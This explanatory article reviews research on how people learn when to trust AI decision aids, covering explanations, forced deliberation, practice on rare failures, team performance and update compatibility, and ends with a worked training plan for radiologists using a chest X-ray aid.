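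The task was much easier than most work with real models. Someone who knew exactly how each version behaved could have been right 97% of the time. The confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC above 0.99, compared with 0.62 to 0.85 for the stated confidence of recent language models. Operators can learn to correct for consistent overconfidence, but they cannot recover information that the confidence doesn't contain. Li and Steyvers also note that their participants had immediate feedback and only a single session, so the experiment does not show how long the learning lasts.

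### Warnings, explanations and thinking first

Suppliers can also tell people about a system's weaknesses. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) divided 418 British adults into five groups before showing them an AI system for detecting skin cancer. One group received little information, and three saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then rated 15 predictions.

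The warning had small and inconsistent effects. The warned group's ratings differed on only some measures from those of the group given little information. The other examples made almost no difference. Ratings also didn't get closer to the system's true accuracy over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants never learned which predictions were right.

The set of 15 cases people saw accounted for about 30% of the variation in how well their ratings for individual cases matched the system's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information. But the system was more accurate in some sets than in others, so even people who gave the same ratings regardless of what they saw would have matched its performance better in some sets. The experiment also did not measure whether people acted on the system's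 advice.

Telling people why a system fails can make them trust it too much. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2003 experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues as evidence that such information helps people avoid both over-reliance and disuse. Those experiments found that people who knew why an aid might err were less likely to abandon it after seeing mistakes, but they also trusted it more when that trust was unwarranted.

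Explanations of individual answers have a similar problem. In the experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 63.9%, and showing what each type of input suggested as well raised it to 66.9%. The share rose because people accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and most of it was right. They did not become better at telling the two apart. With a less accurate system, the same change would have lowered the share of appropriate decisions.

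In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's answer. With help from a simulated system, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the system's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited most. If a hospital adopts such a design, tired staff may therefore look for ways around it.

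### Practising on rare failures

Airlines teach pilots how to handle an engine failure before one happens, and a trainer can similarly collect a model's rare failures. An operator would normally have to work through 3,000 cases to see sixty examples of a condition that occurs in 2% of them, but a trainer can present those sixty in an afternoon. If the system gets all sixty right, the operator can rule out failure rates above about 5% in that condition, whereas six correct cases would rule out only rates above 39%.

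Bainbridge recommended practice by hand or in a simulator, but warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Trainers have one advantage with a learned system because they can run old cases through the actual model and see its real mistakes. They still need to know the correct answers, and the old cases may not include the conditions that cause future errors.

A practice set full of failures could also make people think the system fails often and lead to disuse, so a trainer should tell them how often it fails in normal use. Mozannar and colleagues used selected cases in their teaching experiments, but none of the studies described here measured whether such practice helps professionals catch rare failures months later.

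### Whether the team does better

The usual reason for keeping a person in charge of an AI system is that the two should do better together than either would alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

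The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed more promise. Teams tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. Most of the experiments predate current models, so the average is weak evidence of how today's tools would do.

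A newer paper, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, supports the same conclusion. Even in its best condition, people made fewer appropriate decisions than they would have by accepting every answer the system gave. Pairs made up of a person and an image network did well when a statistical procedure combined their answers, but an operator who cannot tell which of two conflicting answers is right loses much of that advantage.

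### When an update moves the mistakes

An update can invalidate what operators have learned about a system's failures. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

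Suppose there are 1,000 patients. The old version is wrong about 50 of them, all younger, and the doctor catches every mistake because she checks its advice on younger patients. The new version is wrong about 20, all elderly, and she catches none. The system makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but the number that affect patients rises from zero to 20.

Bansal and colleagues measured this effect with the Marvin game. After 75 of 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. In a compatible update, Marvin still made errors on some of the objects it had mislabelled before, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares, but made no new kinds of error. Players earned more than they would have without an update. When the new version made errors on objects it had previously labelled correctly, players did worse than with the old, less accurate version, because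 they had to relearn when Marvin would be wrong.

To measure compatibility, the researchers use this score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

The doctor's new system would score 930/950, or about 98%. A system with a high score can still be unsafe if its few new mistakes fall where the operator has stopped checking.

Bansal and colleagues also trained models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models ranked cases more accurately, but their compatibility with the earlier ones ranged from 40% to 76%. Starting with only 200 examples probably exaggerates the disruption a typical commercial update would cause.

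Developers can reduce it by changing the penalty in training:

total penalty = usual penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old version got right

When λ is 1, the penalty for a mistake is twice as large on a case the old version got right as on one it got wrong. Raising λ at first made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility further lowered accuracy noticeably. Retraining the operator is another option, but Bansal and colleagues warn that frequent updates could make this impractical, and that the changes may be impossible to summarise in terms people can understand.

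### A training plan for one radiologist

Suppose a hospital buys an aid that marks suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Before training its staff, the hospital checks that the aid isn't just detecting chest tubes, the shortcut described earlier. It runs the aid on 3,000 old X-rays for which later scans or treatment confirmed the diagnosis. The aid is wrong on 60, and 30 of these errors are among the 300 X-rays of patients who were lying down and had no tube.

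The aid is wrong on 10% of X-rays in which the patient is lying down and has no tube, and on about 1% of the rest. The radiologist can see both features before looking at the output. Players in Bansal and colleagues' study struggled to discover a boundary when errors occurred on both sides of it, so the trainer tells the radiologist to look again whenever the patient is lying down and has no tube.

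The trainer divides the 60 errors equally among a first test, a teaching set and a second test. Each test also contains 40 X-rays that the aid got right. The teaching set contains 20 such X-rays, each chosen to resemble one of the errors, so that the radiologist does not learn to distrust every X-ray of a patient lying down. The trainer also tells the radiologist that the aid is wrong on only 2% of X-rays in ordinary use.

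For each X-ray, the radiologist first writes down a diagnosis and the percentage chance that the aid will be right. They then see the aid's output and decide whether to accept it. During teaching, they immediately see the confirmed diagnosis and write a one-sentence rule. The trainer checks the rule because half the people in the 2021 experiment drew the wrong lesson. In the two tests, they get no feedback until the end.

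The trainer scores each prediction by its squared error:

score = (stated chance − result)²

Each prediction's score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. A prediction of 90% scores 0.01 when the aid is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The aid is right on two thirds of the test X-rays, so a radiologist who always answers 67% averages 0.22. A lower average means the radiologist can at least partly predict the aid's mistakes.

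The trainer also counts decisions. Invented results might look like this:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 36 of 40 (90%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Difference | 20 points | 58 points |

With only 20 wrong outputs, the radiologist's true rate of accepting them after training could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The hospital shouldn't use small differences in these results to rank its staff.

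In ordinary use, the aid would be wrong on about 20 of 1,000 X-rays. At the rates in the second test, the radiologist would question 14 of those wrong outputs, but also about 120 correct ones. A radiologist who disagrees with the aid should therefore take a second look or ask a colleague, not automatically reverse the output.

Reading the 160 X-rays in the two tests and the teaching set takes a little over five hours at two minutes each. Afterwards, the radiologist reads some X-rays every week without the aid to stay in practice. The hospital repeats the exercise with new cases before it installs an update or a different scanner, and otherwise every six months. Before an update, it runs the old and new versions of the aid on the same old X-rays and starts with those that only the new version gets wrong.

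The experiments support some of these steps better than others. Most of them tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, so applying their results to radiologists is an inference.

| Step | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| State a simple rule about where the aid fails | Simple boundaries were easier to learn in the Marvin game, and written rules helped with traffic lights but not exam questions | Real X-ray errors will follow a rule that is simple enough |
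| Teach with matched cases and immediate feedback | Feedback was necessary in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, while results for selected examples were mixed | Forty cases are enough |
| Diagnose before seeing the output | Reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues | Predicting whether the aid will be right adds to the benefit |
| Score predictions and both acceptance rates | Researchers use similar measures | Better scores mean fewer missed diagnoses |
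| Read some X-rays without the aid | Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade | A weekly session is enough |
| Repeat the exercise before an update | Incompatible updates lowered earnings in the Marvin game | Retraining prevents the loss |
| Otherwise repeat every six months | None of these experiments tested an interval | The interval is a guess, to shorten if scores have dropped |
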